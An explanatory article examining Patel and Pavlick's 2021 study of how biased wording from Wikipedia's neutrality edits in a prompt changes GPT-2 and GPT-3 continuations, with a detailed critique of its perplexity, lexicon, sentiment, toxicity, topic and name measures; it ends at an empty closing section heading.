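# Patel and Pavlick (2021) on how biased wording in a prompt changes what language models write

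## What makes a wording biased, and what did Patel and Pavlick ask?

Biased wording tilts a reader towards or against a statement without giving a reason. For example, a Wikipedia editor replaced "claimed" with "stated" in the sentence "Kuypers claimed that the mainstream press in America tends to favor liberal viewpoints." Both versions attribute the same opinion to Kuypers without vouching for it, but a writer who chooses "claimed" hints that Kuypers may be wrong, while one who chooses "stated" only reports the remark. The example comes from *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013), a study of how Wikipedia's editors remove slant from articles.

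Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?*, asked whether such wording also affects language models, programs that continue a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The text a user gives a model is the prompt, and the text the model then produces is a generation. In one of their prompts, President Bush makes a statement about the Patriot Act in a June 2005 speech. One version uses "claimed" to report the statement, and the other uses "said". Patel and Pavlick, both at Brown University, used 11,735 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia's editing history to test whether such differences in wording affect what a model writes next. They varied only the prompt and did not study which verbs a model would choose in its own reporting.

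The paper appeared in November 2021 at EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, which met online and in Punta Cana. Its title is *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?* in the PDF but *Was it “stated” or was it “claimed”?* in the conference's online record. The abstracts also differ, and the online one makes a stronger claim. According to the online abstract, biased prompts lead to text that is "on average, more polarised and more skewed towards controversial entities and events". In the PDF, the text is still described as more polarised, but it only "anecdotally, appears" more skewed.

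Patel and Pavlick had reason to expect some effect, because models learn from web text by many writers, where a seemingly neutral word may often appear alongside particular opinions and topics. If "claimed" appears mostly in reports of disputes, a model may continue a prompt containing it as if it were about a dispute. They thought either result would be informative. A model whose output didn't change with the verb would be missing part of what language conveys, whereas a sensitive model might write more slanted text because a user chose a word carelessly.

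Patel and Pavlick studied two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI calls it "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of its prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Its design is similar, but it has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 1.5 billion in the largest GPT-2.

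Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 had the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave GPT-3 such training because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers tuned the model towards what people preferred. Without this training, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated the sentence about Bush as text to continue, not as a question or a request. Training on next-token prediction should make a model react to wording to some extent, but it was an open question whether changing a single verb would have a noticeable effect.

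Pavlick had already studied such verbs in Ross and Pavlick (2019), *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?* They collected about 1,500 sentences with 137 different verb constructions and asked whether a reader may infer that p is true from a sentence such as "X said that p". They compared human raters with BERT, a model they used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. By the standard classification, neither "say that" nor "claim that" permits any conclusion about p, but the raters tended to accept p after verbs of this class, and BERT showed the same tendency more strongly. Since the classification puts the two verbs in the same class, any difference between "said" and "claimed" must lie in something it leaves out. Patel and Pavlick (2021) looked for that difference in what a model writes next.

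### The kinds of biased wording

Patel and Pavlick took their categories from Recasens and colleagues, who found two broad classes of bias. Epistemological bias changes how believable a statement seems by taking it for granted or casting doubt on it, in a way that readers can easily miss. Framing bias consists of subjective or one-sided words that reveal the writer's position, and it is usually easier to spot. Patel and Pavlick use "framing effect" more broadly, for a change in a reader's or model's response caused by either class of wording. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on slanted news, still lists both classes among the forms of linguistic bias.

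Assertive verbs present a statement as something that somebody puts forward. "Claimed" and "stated" in the Kuypers pair are both assertive. So are the verbs in one of Patel and Pavlick's prompts, where "Israel argues that" certain restrictions are necessary becomes "Israel says that". "Argues" implies that the case still has to be made, so it leaves more doubt than "says" about whether the restrictions are necessary. Spinde and colleagues define assertive verbs as ones that state definitely that something is true, which does not fit "claim". In Recasens and colleagues' account, the degree of certainty depends on the verb.

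Factive verbs presuppose that the statement after them is true. One Wikipedia article said that research "revealed that" a meditation technique produces a unique state, until an editor changed the verb to "indicated". Only something true can be revealed, so a reader has to accept the finding to make sense of the original sentence. The presupposition remains when the verb is negated. Ross and Pavlick give the example "He does not know that the answer is 5", which still implies that the answer is 5.

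Implicative verbs indicate whether an action took place, and negating them reverses the conclusion. "She managed to pass" implies that she passed, while "she did not manage to pass" implies that she didn't. Recasens and colleagues class these verbs as a type of entailment, where the truth of one expression follows from another, as killing follows from murder. In their example, a computer engineer is "coerced into accepting a plea bargain", which an editor changed to "accepted a plea bargain". The engineer accepts the bargain in both versions, but only the original says that the engineer was unwilling. This is a difference in fact as well as tone, so a model that continues the two versions differently could be reacting to the missing fact.

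Hedges reduce the writer's commitment to a statement. In one example, an editor cut "possibly" from a sentence saying that cheaper rural living means "a possibly higher standard of living". Patel and Pavlick also treat "claims" as a hedge. In the biased version of another example, "China claims that they only suffered" a certain number of losses, while in the neutral version China "only suffered" them. The editor's change presents China's claim as fact, and many readers would call the result less neutral than the original.

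The remaining kinds belong to framing bias. Subjective intensifiers are adjectives or adverbs that add force, as in "Schnabel himself did the fantastic reproductions of Basquiat's work", where an editor replaced "fantastic" with "accurate". One-sided terms come from the vocabulary of one party to a dispute. In "Israeli forces liberated the eastern half of Jerusalem", "liberated" was changed to "captured", which describes the same event without implying that the city was being set free.

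### Why the same word can be slanted or fair

The same word can be biased in one sentence and neutral in another, so a list of biased words is not enough to identify biased wording. In an article on a conspiracy theory, an editor replaced "pointed out" with "said" in a sentence about people who held that the theory had been disproved. In an article on slavery, an editor made the opposite kind of change, replacing "clearly states" with "points out" in a sentence about an author, Cooper, who called slavery a horrible and cruel practice. Hardly anyone disputes that slavery was cruel, but "states" leaves the point open and makes it look like Cooper's private opinion.

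Recasens and colleagues conclude from such cases that a factive verb is unbiased if the community (reliable sources and the like) accepts the statement without controversy, and biased if only one viewpoint accepts it. Neutrality therefore depends on what a community believes as well as on the wording, so nobody can judge it from the sentence alone. When Recasens and colleagues tested methods of automatically detecting biased words, Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid identified the biased word in only 10% of the sentences.

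Linguists still disagree about which verbs are factive, and the classification of "point out" is unsettled. Recasens and colleagues first group it with "claim", as an assertive verb that casts doubt, and a little later discuss it as a factive. Patel and Pavlick list it as a factive. Hooper (1975) may explain the inconsistency. *On assertive predicates* treats assertive versus nonassertive and factive versus nonfactive as separate distinctions, so a verb can be both assertive and factive.

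Editors deleted "possibly" in one place and inserted "may" in another, depending on what they thought the facts supported, so some of the biased sentences have the more doubtful wording and some have the more confident one. If a hedge in the prompt makes a model's text more tentative, biased prompts will produce more tentative text in some pairs and less tentative text in others, and these effects will partly cancel out in the average. A small average difference could therefore hide larger effects of particular words.

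People do not find these biases obvious either. Recasens and colleagues showed online workers 230 biased sentences, each with one word that an editor had changed, and asked them to name the word that introduced the bias. The workers chose the editor's word 30% of the time, which is far better than chance but means they missed it in most cases. Patel and Pavlick cite this work as evidence that humans recognise framing effects in writing, but it only partly supports that claim.

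### Where the sentence pairs came from

Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a "neutral point of view", or NPOV, which means representing all significant published views fairly and in proportion. Editors can tag an article they think breaks this rule, which places it in a category of NPOV disputes. Recasens and colleagues collected all 7,464 articles that were or had been in this category, along with some 2.7 million past versions. A program then extracted the changes between versions.

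Most changes to a disputed article are unrelated to bias, such as spelling fixes, simplified sentences and vandalism. To filter these out, Recasens and colleagues kept a change only if the editor's comment on the revision mentioned POV or NPOV. They also required the old and new wording to be at most five words each, and dropped changes that only added a link or altered a few characters. This left 16,819 edits, which make up the NPOV corpus. Patel and Pavlick drew their pairs from this corpus, using the sentence before each edit as the biased prompt and the sentence after it as the neutral prompt.

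The great merit of this procedure is that the examples are sentences real editors objected to, rather than ones invented for an experiment. But the labels "biased" and "neutral" therefore reflect one editor's judgement during a dispute, and an editor who writes "NPOV" in a comment may be pushing their own point of view. Neither the comment nor the five-word limit prevents this.

Recasens and colleagues classified a sample of 100 edits from the corpus. Of these, 57 involved framing bias, with 38 one-sided terms and 19 subjective intensifiers. The other 43 involved epistemological bias, with 25 entailments (the class that includes implicative verbs), 11 assertive verbs, 4 hedges and 3 factive verbs.

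Verbs like "claimed", which gave Patel and Pavlick's paper its title, thus make up only about one edit in nine. The sample is small, and 11 in 100 is compatible with anything from roughly 6% to 19% of the whole corpus, but even at the upper end, four edits in five would be of some other kind. The largest group consists of pairs such as "terrorist" and "paramilitary" or "pro-life" and "anti-abortion". It would be less surprising for a model to continue these differently, since each term belongs to the vocabulary of a particular camp and probably appears on different web pages. An average over all the pairs mostly reflects loaded nouns and adjectives and changes of content like the engineer's plea bargain, so it could be clearly positive even if replacing "said" with "claimed" had no effect on the models.

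## How was the experiment run, and did the style of the text change?

Before running the experiment, Patel and Pavlick filtered the 16,819 edits in the NPOV corpus to remove those that only added a link or symbol or corrected spelling. To catch spelling corrections, they removed edits with a Levenshtein distance below four, meaning that fewer than four single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements would turn the old wording into the new. Changing "claimed" to "said" takes exactly four such steps, so it just passes the filter. Changing "was" to "is" takes two, so the filter removes it even though the edit alters the meaning.

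After filtering, 11,735 pairs remained. Recasens and colleagues had already applied almost the same filter when they built the corpus, so it is unclear why filtering again removed another 30% of the edits.

Patel and Pavlick gave both sentences of each pair to four sizes of GPT-2, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each model wrote three continuations of every sentence, each up to 300 tokens long. This makes up to 35,205 texts per model from biased prompts, which Patel and Pavlick call B, and as many from neutral prompts, which they call N. The letters describe only the prompts, so a text in B may itself be neutral.

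Patel and Pavlick got access to GPT-3 only after the conference had accepted their paper, and then repeated the analysis with it. They give the length limit for GPT-3 as 300 words instead of 300 tokens. This may just be loose phrasing, but 300 words usually come to more than 300 tokens, so the GPT-3 texts could be somewhat longer.

### How the models chose their words

A single continuation per prompt would show little, because the models pick each token partly by chance and would continue the same prompt differently on a second run. Two settings control how much chance is involved.

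Patel and Pavlick used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At a temperature t, the probability of a token with score u is exp(u/t) divided by the sum of exp(u/t) over all tokens, so lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens even likelier. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook on language processing, gives an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1.

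The other setting is the threshold p in nucleus sampling, which Patel and Pavlick set to 0.85. At each step, this method keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the four-word example, the model would keep "all", "the" and "your", which together have a probability of 0.92, and would never write "that". Dividing by 0.92 gives the three words probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

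Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because the alternatives worked badly. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together come up often enough to make a text incoherent. When GPT-2 continued a story about unicorns by sampling from all tokens, it soon produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". When it searched for the most probable text instead, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

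Discarding unlikely tokens also limits what Patel and Pavlick could observe. If "claimed" changes only the probabilities of the discarded tokens, the effect will not appear in the generated text.

### What the continuations looked like

In the Bush example, the prompt reports his statement that the Patriot Act had helped bring charges against more than 400 suspects. When the verb was "claimed", GPT-2 described a Texas voter shot dead during a fight between Bush and two terrorists. When it was "said", GPT-2 made up a quotation from Bush about a legal agreement, then moved on to domestic violence policy and *Roe v. Wade*. The "claimed" version is more violent, but both are close to nonsense, and nothing in the shooting story casts doubt on Bush's statement.

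A pair about romantic comedies shows the influence of the wording more clearly. In the biased prompt, people sometimes "dismissed" these films as "chick flicks", and GPT-2 wrote a lecture to male readers about what most men think of the characters. In the neutral prompt, people "called" them that, and GPT-2 began a dry history of the genre. But any two continuations would differ by chance, and Patel and Pavlick chose which ones to print, so their case depends on the totals.

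### The perplexity test

To test whether B and N differ overall, Patel and Pavlick trained two language models from scratch, one on B and one on N, and measured how well each model predicted texts from both sets. If the wording of the prompts had no effect, B and N would be samples of the same kind of text, and each model should predict both about equally well.

Patel and Pavlick used perplexity as their measure. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, explain it with a language of only three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. If a model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" falls to 1.89, because most of that text is easy to predict. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gave each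 token that actually came next. It rises when the test text is unlike the training text. Jurafsky and Martin give the extreme example of a model trained on Shakespeare, which is nearly useless for predicting the *Wall Street Journal*.

For the 124M version of GPT-2, the model trained on B had a perplexity of 30.24 on B and 35.13 on N, while the model trained on N had 31.50 on N and 37.40 on B. Each model did worse on the set it had not trained on. Patel and Pavlick needed both results, since the first alone could have meant that N was simply harder to predict, perhaps because it was more varied. In that case, both models would have done worse on N.

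The natural logarithm of the ratio between two perplexities gives the gap in nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. For the model trained on B, the gap is ln(35.13/30.24), or about 0.15 nats per token. This model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 3.3% in B and 2.8% in N.

| Model that wrote the texts | Trained on B: tested on B | Trained on B: tested on N | Gap (nats per token) | Trained on N: tested on N | Trained on N: tested on B | Gap (nats per token) |
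|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 30.24 | 35.13 | 0.15 | 31.50 | 37.40 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 30.33 | 34.23 | 0.12 | 30.45 | 34.60 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 29.78 | 31.50 | 0.06 | 30.33 | 31.78 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 29.45 | 34.60 | 0.16 | 29.90 | 34.98 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 29.01 | 33.90 | 0.16 | 30.30 | 35.10 | 0.15 |

All ten gaps are in the same direction. They are much smaller for the 774M model, where the model trained on B had a perplexity of 29.78 on B and 31.50 on N. The corresponding figures for GPT-3 are 29.01 and 33.90, so its gap is close to that of the smallest GPT-2.

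A gap of 0.15 nats per token adds up to 45 nats over a text of 300 tokens. If individual texts were close to this average, the two trained models could be used together to identify, almost without error, which kind of prompt had produced a text. That would be a very large effect for prompts that differ by a few words, and Patel and Pavlick's other measurements of GPT-2 show little sign of an effect that large. They did not report the gap between two sets of continuations of the same prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.15 nats comes from the wording.

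### Counting loaded words

Perplexity can show that two sets of texts differ, but not whether one is more slanted. Patel and Pavlick therefore counted words from nine lists compiled by earlier researchers, such as lists of hedges, reporting verbs and emotional words. For each text they calculated lexicon coverage, the percentage of its words on a given list, and compared the averages for B and N.

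Emotional words differed most. Positive words such as "joyful" made up 5.0% of the words in B and 4.0% in N, and negative words such as "foolish" made up 4.9% and 3.8%. In a 200-word text, that is about two extra positive words and two extra negative ones. Strongly subjective words such as "dishonor" differed less, at 7.8% in B and 7.3% in N, and weakly subjective words such as "widely" barely differed, at 11.1% and 11.0%.

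Simple copying could explain part of the increase. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 becomes more likely to repeat a phrase each time it occurs in a text. Many biased prompts contain a loaded word, such as "fantastic", that the editor removed from the neutral version. If a model repeats this word, the count for B rises even if the rest of its text is no more emotional.

Hedges and implicative verbs were also more common in B than in N for every size of GPT-2. Patel and Pavlick show these results only in charts, and in the appendix they call the differences in coverage "very small". Few edits in the corpus involve a hedge, so if the increase in hedges is real, most of it probably comes from prompts where the editor changed something else.

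The differences between B and N were negligible for assertive, factive and reporting verbs. Patel and Pavlick therefore did not show that slanted reporting verbs in a prompt lead a model to write more of them.

Patel and Pavlick's method could hardly have detected a switch from neutral to slanted verbs, because their list of assertive verbs includes "says" as well as "claim" and "allege". If a model wrote "claimed" everywhere it would otherwise have written "said", its coverage would stay the same. Detecting the switch would require counting slanted and neutral verbs separately.

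The evidence on factive verbs is even thinner. In the main text, Patel and Pavlick describe a list of 98 factives that occur in 4,028 prompts, but in the appendix they give 25 factives in 373 prompts. The appendix is probably right, because the main text gives exactly the same figures for hedges and probably repeats them here by mistake. If factives occur in so few prompts, a change in how models respond to "revealed" would barely move an average over thousands of texts.

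### Sentiment, and a likely misprint

Patel and Pavlick also used a version of BERT to classify the sentiment of each generated sentence. They had trained it on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews with human sentiment ratings, and it classified 90.33% of the validation sentences correctly.

As a check, they first classified the sentiment of the prompts. Of the biased prompts, 69% were classified as neutral, 10% as positive and 21% as negative, compared with 67%, 13% and 20% of the neutral prompts, so by this measure the editors' changes had almost no effect on sentiment. The generated texts did differ. For GPT-2, B contained more positive and more negative sentences than N, although Patel and Pavlick show this only in a chart.

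Patel and Pavlick give percentages for GPT-3, but these cannot all be correct. As printed, 54% of the sentences in B were neutral, 46% negative and 23% positive, which adds up to 123%. The corresponding figures for N are 31%, 30% and 16%, which add up to 77%. The two "neutral" figures were most likely swapped, because exchanging them brings both totals to exactly 100%. The exchange also makes the numbers fit Patel and Pavlick's conclusion that neutral prompts lead to less polarised text, whereas the printed figures show more neutral sentences in B than in N.

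With the figures swapped, 69% of GPT-3's sentences were positive or negative after biased prompts, compared with 46% after neutral ones. This difference is much larger than in GPT-2's lexicon counts, which differed by one or two words per hundred. Negative sentences outnumbered positive ones by about two to one in both sets, so the biased prompts seem to have made the text more emotional without making it more negative on balance.

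The reliability of these percentages depends on how Patel and Pavlick identified neutral sentences, which they do not explain. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), who included SST-2 in their *GLUE* set of language tests, describe it as having only two labels, positive and negative, so a classifier trained on it has no neutral category to choose. Patel and Pavlick may have counted a sentence as neutral when the classifier was unsure. If so, a different cutoff could make the 23-point difference larger or smaller.

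Film reviews are also very different from text about politics and religion, so the classifier's 90% accuracy may not hold for the latter. It scored as negative a GPT-3 sentence about laymen who should "work tirelessly to build up the local parishes", which most readers would take as neutral or even admiring. It might also score a sober sentence about a war as negative because of its subject, so some of the apparent change in sentiment could be a change of topic.

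### Larger models did not react more strongly

Patel and Pavlick found no significant correlation between a model's size and its response to biased wording. In the perplexity test, the average of the two gaps is 0.16 nats per token for the 124M model, 0.12 for the 355M model, 0.05 for the 774M model, 0.16 for the largest GPT-2, and 0.15 for GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. Five models are too few to rule out a modest trend, and the dip at 774M has no obvious explanation. If chance in training the new models caused it, the other gaps could be off by a similar amount.

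There is little reason to assume that more capable models are less sensitive to wording. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters and found that models with high accuracy on each version of a question were not always robust to changes in phrasing. Patel and Pavlick emphasise that even their smallest model responded to the prompts' wording. They infer that a model need not be particularly powerful to associate such words with the topics and contexts where they usually appear.

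## Did the models change the subject, and was the wording the cause?

Biased wording in a prompt might change what a model writes about as well as how emotional the text is. Patel and Pavlick used a toxicity detector, a topic model and a comparison of names to check whether the subject changed.

### Toxicity scores

Perspective API, a tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language. For the largest GPT-2, the average score was 0.19 in B and 0.16 in N, a difference Patel and Pavlick do not consider significant. The scores mostly overlapped, though slightly more sentences in B scored high.

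Perspective's toxicity score often depends on a text's subject instead of its tone. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests just for naming an identity. The Wikipedia prompts contained nothing offensive and scored low, averaging 0.12 for the biased versions and 0.11 for the neutral ones. Patel and Pavlick therefore took a high score in the generated text as a sign that the model had moved towards a sensitive subject, such as religion or sexuality, rather than as a measure of toxicity.

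In one example, the prompt mentions that Winston Churchill had praised Mussolini. After the biased version, GPT-2 wrote about Hitler, and a sentence describing Nazi Germany as a backward country scored 0.40. After the neutral version, GPT-2 wrote about a young magazine writer, and no sentence scored above 0.10. Patel and Pavlick say such examples are rare. The editor had mainly changed "a commonplace comparison" to a comparison that "was made", which doesn't obviously explain why GPT-2 brought up Hitler.

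Insults also raise Perspective scores, so a higher score need not mean that the subject changed. B contained more negative words than N, which could explain the difference of 0.03. Counting references to religion or sexuality would have been a more direct test.

Patel and Pavlick report no statistical test of this difference, so by "significant" they may mean "large". Suppose the average score varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is probably too high. With 11,735 prompts on each side, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0026, and the observed difference of 0.03 is more than ten times that. So the difference, though small, is unlikely to be due to chance.

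According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the measurement with the original tool. Hartmann and colleagues also criticise Jigsaw for retraining Perspective's model without labelling the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%.

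### Topics

Patel and Pavlick applied latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) to B and N together. LDA finds topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, and estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic. They tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 topics and kept 10, which gave the most coherent topics. In the main text, they report no significant difference between B and N and conclude that the general subject stayed the same.

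The appendix is harder to interpret. It lists two topics with more texts from biased prompts, three with more from neutral prompts and five with no clear difference. Patel and Pavlick label the figures as the probability of each topic given a biased prompt, but those probabilities should add up to 1, and the ten figures add up to 5.57. Each figure is more likely the share of a topic's texts that came from the kind of prompt that produced more of them. If so, biased prompts produced 67% of the texts in the most uneven topic, about twice as many as neutral prompts did.

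However, the leading words of that topic include "british" and "irgun" (a Jewish paramilitary group in British-ruled Palestine) as well as "sox" and "season", which presumably come from baseball. We can learn little about the subject of the texts from an imbalance in such a mixed topic. The topic with "claimed" among its leading words and the one with "said" were both evenly divided between biased and neutral prompts.

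### Names

For the third measure, Patel and Pavlick used a program to pick out proper nouns. They counted a name only if it appeared in at least two of the three continuations of a prompt, which removes many chance mentions. They then gave each name a score for B:

score = log(1 + f1) × log(1 + n/f2)

Here f1 is the number of times the name occurs in B, f2 is the number of texts in N that contain it, and n is the total number of generations. The score is high for names that are frequent in B and rare in N. Scores for the neutral side use the same formula with B and N swapped.

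An example with invented counts shows how the formula behaves. Suppose n is 35,205 and a name occurs 400 times in B. If 100 texts in N contain the name, its score with natural logarithms is 5.99 × 5.87, or about 35.2. If 400 texts in N contain it, the score is 5.99 × 4.49, or about 26.9. The score falls by less than a quarter when four times as many texts in N contain the name.

A high score is thus weak evidence that a name is more common in one set, and Patel and Pavlick do not discuss this problem. With the same n, a name that occurs once in each of about 190 texts in both sets would score 27.5, and only one of the 32 scores they print for GPT-2 is higher. If n is the number of prompts instead of texts, a name that is equally common in both sets can score up to 22.0, which is still higher than 25 of the 32 scores.

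| Model | Top names after biased prompts | Top names after neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | Israel 24.1, Gaza 22.2, Muslim 21.5, Christ 21.1 | Korea 24.4, Russia 22.3, North 21.8, US 21.7 |
| GPT-2, 355M | Israel 22.5, Jews 21.0, Serbia 20.9, Trump 20.9 | Padres 22.1, National 20.9, Junior 20.7, TM 20.5 |
| GPT-2, 774M | Mwa 30.8, Trump 21.5, Rabbi 19.9, God 19.6 | Duke 21.6, Scot 20.5, Obama 19.7, Yoga 19.5 |
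| GPT-2, 1.5B | Trump 18.6, Kosovo 18.4, Muslim 17.8, Pakistan 17.8 | Buckley 21.0, TM 20.5, Lott 19.2, Ireland 19.0 |
| GPT-3, 175B | Amin 30.5, Georgia 30.1, Passo 29.4, Japan 23.1, Sirach 22.5 | Brazil 30.1, Moscow 25.9, Jefferson 22.9, Northern 22.4, Serbs 22.4 |

For GPT-2, the names on the biased side look more controversial. Trump is among the top four for three of the four model sizes, and Israel and Muslim are each among the top four for two. But the neutral side includes Russia, Korea and Obama, which are also controversial. Patel and Pavlick describe "TM" as a medical technique, but it probably stands for Transcendental Meditation, since "tm" and "meditation" are leading words of the same topic in their LDA model. A fairer test would be to have people rate the names without knowing which side each came from.

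For GPT-3, Patel and Pavlick saw no obvious trend in the names, so the PDF's cautious abstract fits the evidence better than the stronger claim in the conference's online abstract. The online abstract mentions only GPT-2, so they probably wrote it before they had results for GPT-3.

### Which words made the difference?

The experiment's main strength is that its prompts come in pairs. Both versions have the same subject and nearly the same words, so B cannot differ from N just because, say, more of its prompts are about Israel. But the pairing can only show that the edits as a whole had an effect. Patel and Pavlick do not address most of the other explanations below.

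Patel and Pavlick don't break down any of their results by the kind of word the editor changed, so the effect of "claimed" alone is unknown. They report that 1,731 prompts contain an assertive verb, but the editor may have left the verb alone and changed an adjective elsewhere in the sentence. If assertive verbs make up 11% of the edits, as in Recasens and colleagues' sample, about 1,300 pairs would be available for a separate analysis. An even better test would take sentences containing "said" and change only that word to "claimed".

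Some edits also change the facts, as with the engineer's plea bargain. In another example from Recasens and colleagues, an editor changed "murdered three policemen" to "killed three policemen", which doesn't imply that the killing was unlawful and premeditated. Human raters could identify the pairs that differ in content so that researchers could analyse the rest separately.

### How much of the difference is chance?

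Continuations of the same prompt can differ widely. Patel and Pavlick's appendix gives three that the largest GPT-2 wrote for a sentence about media bias. One discusses American politics and people of colour, another moves from travel writers to the free market, and the third is about Iran and Israeli soldiers. If the one about Iran had followed a biased prompt and the one about travel writers a neutral prompt, they would have looked like evidence that biased wording shifts the text towards controversy.

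The same doubt applies to a GPT-3 example. An editor had changed "Christian grouping" to "denomination" in a sentence about the Church of Ireland. GPT-3 followed the original sentence with text about "draconian laws" and a stranglehold over homosexuals, but described parish work after the edited one. It is hard to see why the word "grouping" would lead to the first text.

Patel and Pavlick estimated the role of chance in their word counts by resampling the data 1,000 times, but they gave no such estimate for perplexity, topics or names. As a control, a model could write six continuations of every neutral prompt, with three assigned at random to each of two sets. Any differences between the sets would show how much variation chance alone produces.

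Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a test of this kind for individual prompts. They measure how similar the answers to one prompt are to each other and to the answers to a changed prompt. They shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Three continuations per prompt are too few. Six texts can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so no pair of prompts could produce a p-value below 0.05. Researchers would need more continuations or a test that combines many pairs.

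Patel and Pavlick do not say how they divided the texts between training and testing, which is a further problem for the perplexity results. Two continuations of a prompt may have been in the training text and the third in the test text. This overlap alone would not create a gap between B and N, since training on B would also include texts from the near-identical partners of the neutral prompts. But details of a particular pair, such as the repeated use of "terrorist" where the other version has "paramilitary", could still help the model predict the test text, and the gap would then not show that biased prompts lead to a common style. To rule this out, researchers would have to keep all the texts from a pair together, in either the training or the test text.

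A more direct measure is possible because GPT-2's weights are public. Researchers could take a text from B and calculate the probability GPT-2 assigns to it after the biased prompt and after the neutral one. The difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged over many texts, measures how strongly a text indicates which prompt produced it. This would show whether the perplexity gap of about 45 nats per 300-token text is realistic.

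### Would any rewording have the same effect?

Even a difference too large to be chance may have nothing to do with slant. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". The share of "yes" answers rose from 87% to 95%. The dots may not be the only cause, because in one place in the paper the second question is whether he was "a great man". As a control, they compared the first question with itself and found no such difference.

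Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that researchers should compare every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased a sentence instead. They also reanalysed an earlier study of how two Llama models respond to changes in patients' gender and style of writing. Of 24 effects, 14 were larger than the random variation between answers to the same prompt, but 12 of those were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase that changed about as many tokens.

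A suitable paraphrase for Patel and Pavlick's experiment would replace one neutral word with another, such as "said" with "stated". If this changed the generated text as much as replacing "said" with "claimed", the doubt that "claimed" expresses would not explain the change. The paraphrases must alter about as many tokens as the biased edits do, because Yang and colleagues found that answers changed more often when a paraphrase altered more tokens.

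This objection is more serious for the perplexity results than for the emotional words, because perplexity can pick up any difference between the sets, whatever its direction. Arbitrary rewordings should add emotional words in some pairs and remove them in others, so the effects should mostly cancel out, but B had more emotional words than N. A consistent shift can still be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues found such a shift when they changed the gender in short biographies. The female versions made a model slightly more likely to choose "nurse" over "professor".

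### Would other settings give the same result?

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, showed how much such results can depend on the method. They had GPT-2 and GPT-3 continue prompts about different groups of people and calculated the ratio between the groups' average scores. For one set of GPT-3 texts, the toxicity ratio was 1.83 with Detoxify but 0.85 with Perspective, so the two tools disagreed about which group received the more toxic text. With a different set of prompts, the tools agreed, as both ratios were above 1.

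Text length also affected the results. In one test of GPT-2, texts about women were 1.07 times as toxic as texts about men after 10 tokens and 1.43 times as toxic after 50. With 10-token texts, changing the temperature from 0.6 to 1 reversed which gender's texts were more toxic.

Bias results for newer models still depend on how the models are tested. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six models and found that mentioning gender in the prompt or adding an instruction made them favour "they" over "he". Small changes to the prompts of two existing bias tests sometimes reversed the results. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, compared three small models. Mistral 7B appeared the most biased when it had to choose from a list of answers and the least biased when it could answer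 freely. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali stereotypes, found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased agreement with biased statements from 0.36 to 0.43, but bias in the generated text showed no steady trend.

These studies mostly concern bias about groups of people, so they do not show that Patel and Pavlick's results would reverse under other settings. B is more emotional than N according to both the word lists and the sentiment classifier, so a fault in one tool is less likely to have produced the result. But Patel and Pavlick tried only one temperature, one nucleus sampling threshold and one maximum length for each model.

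## Do newer models react to how a claim is reported, and should a neutral model?

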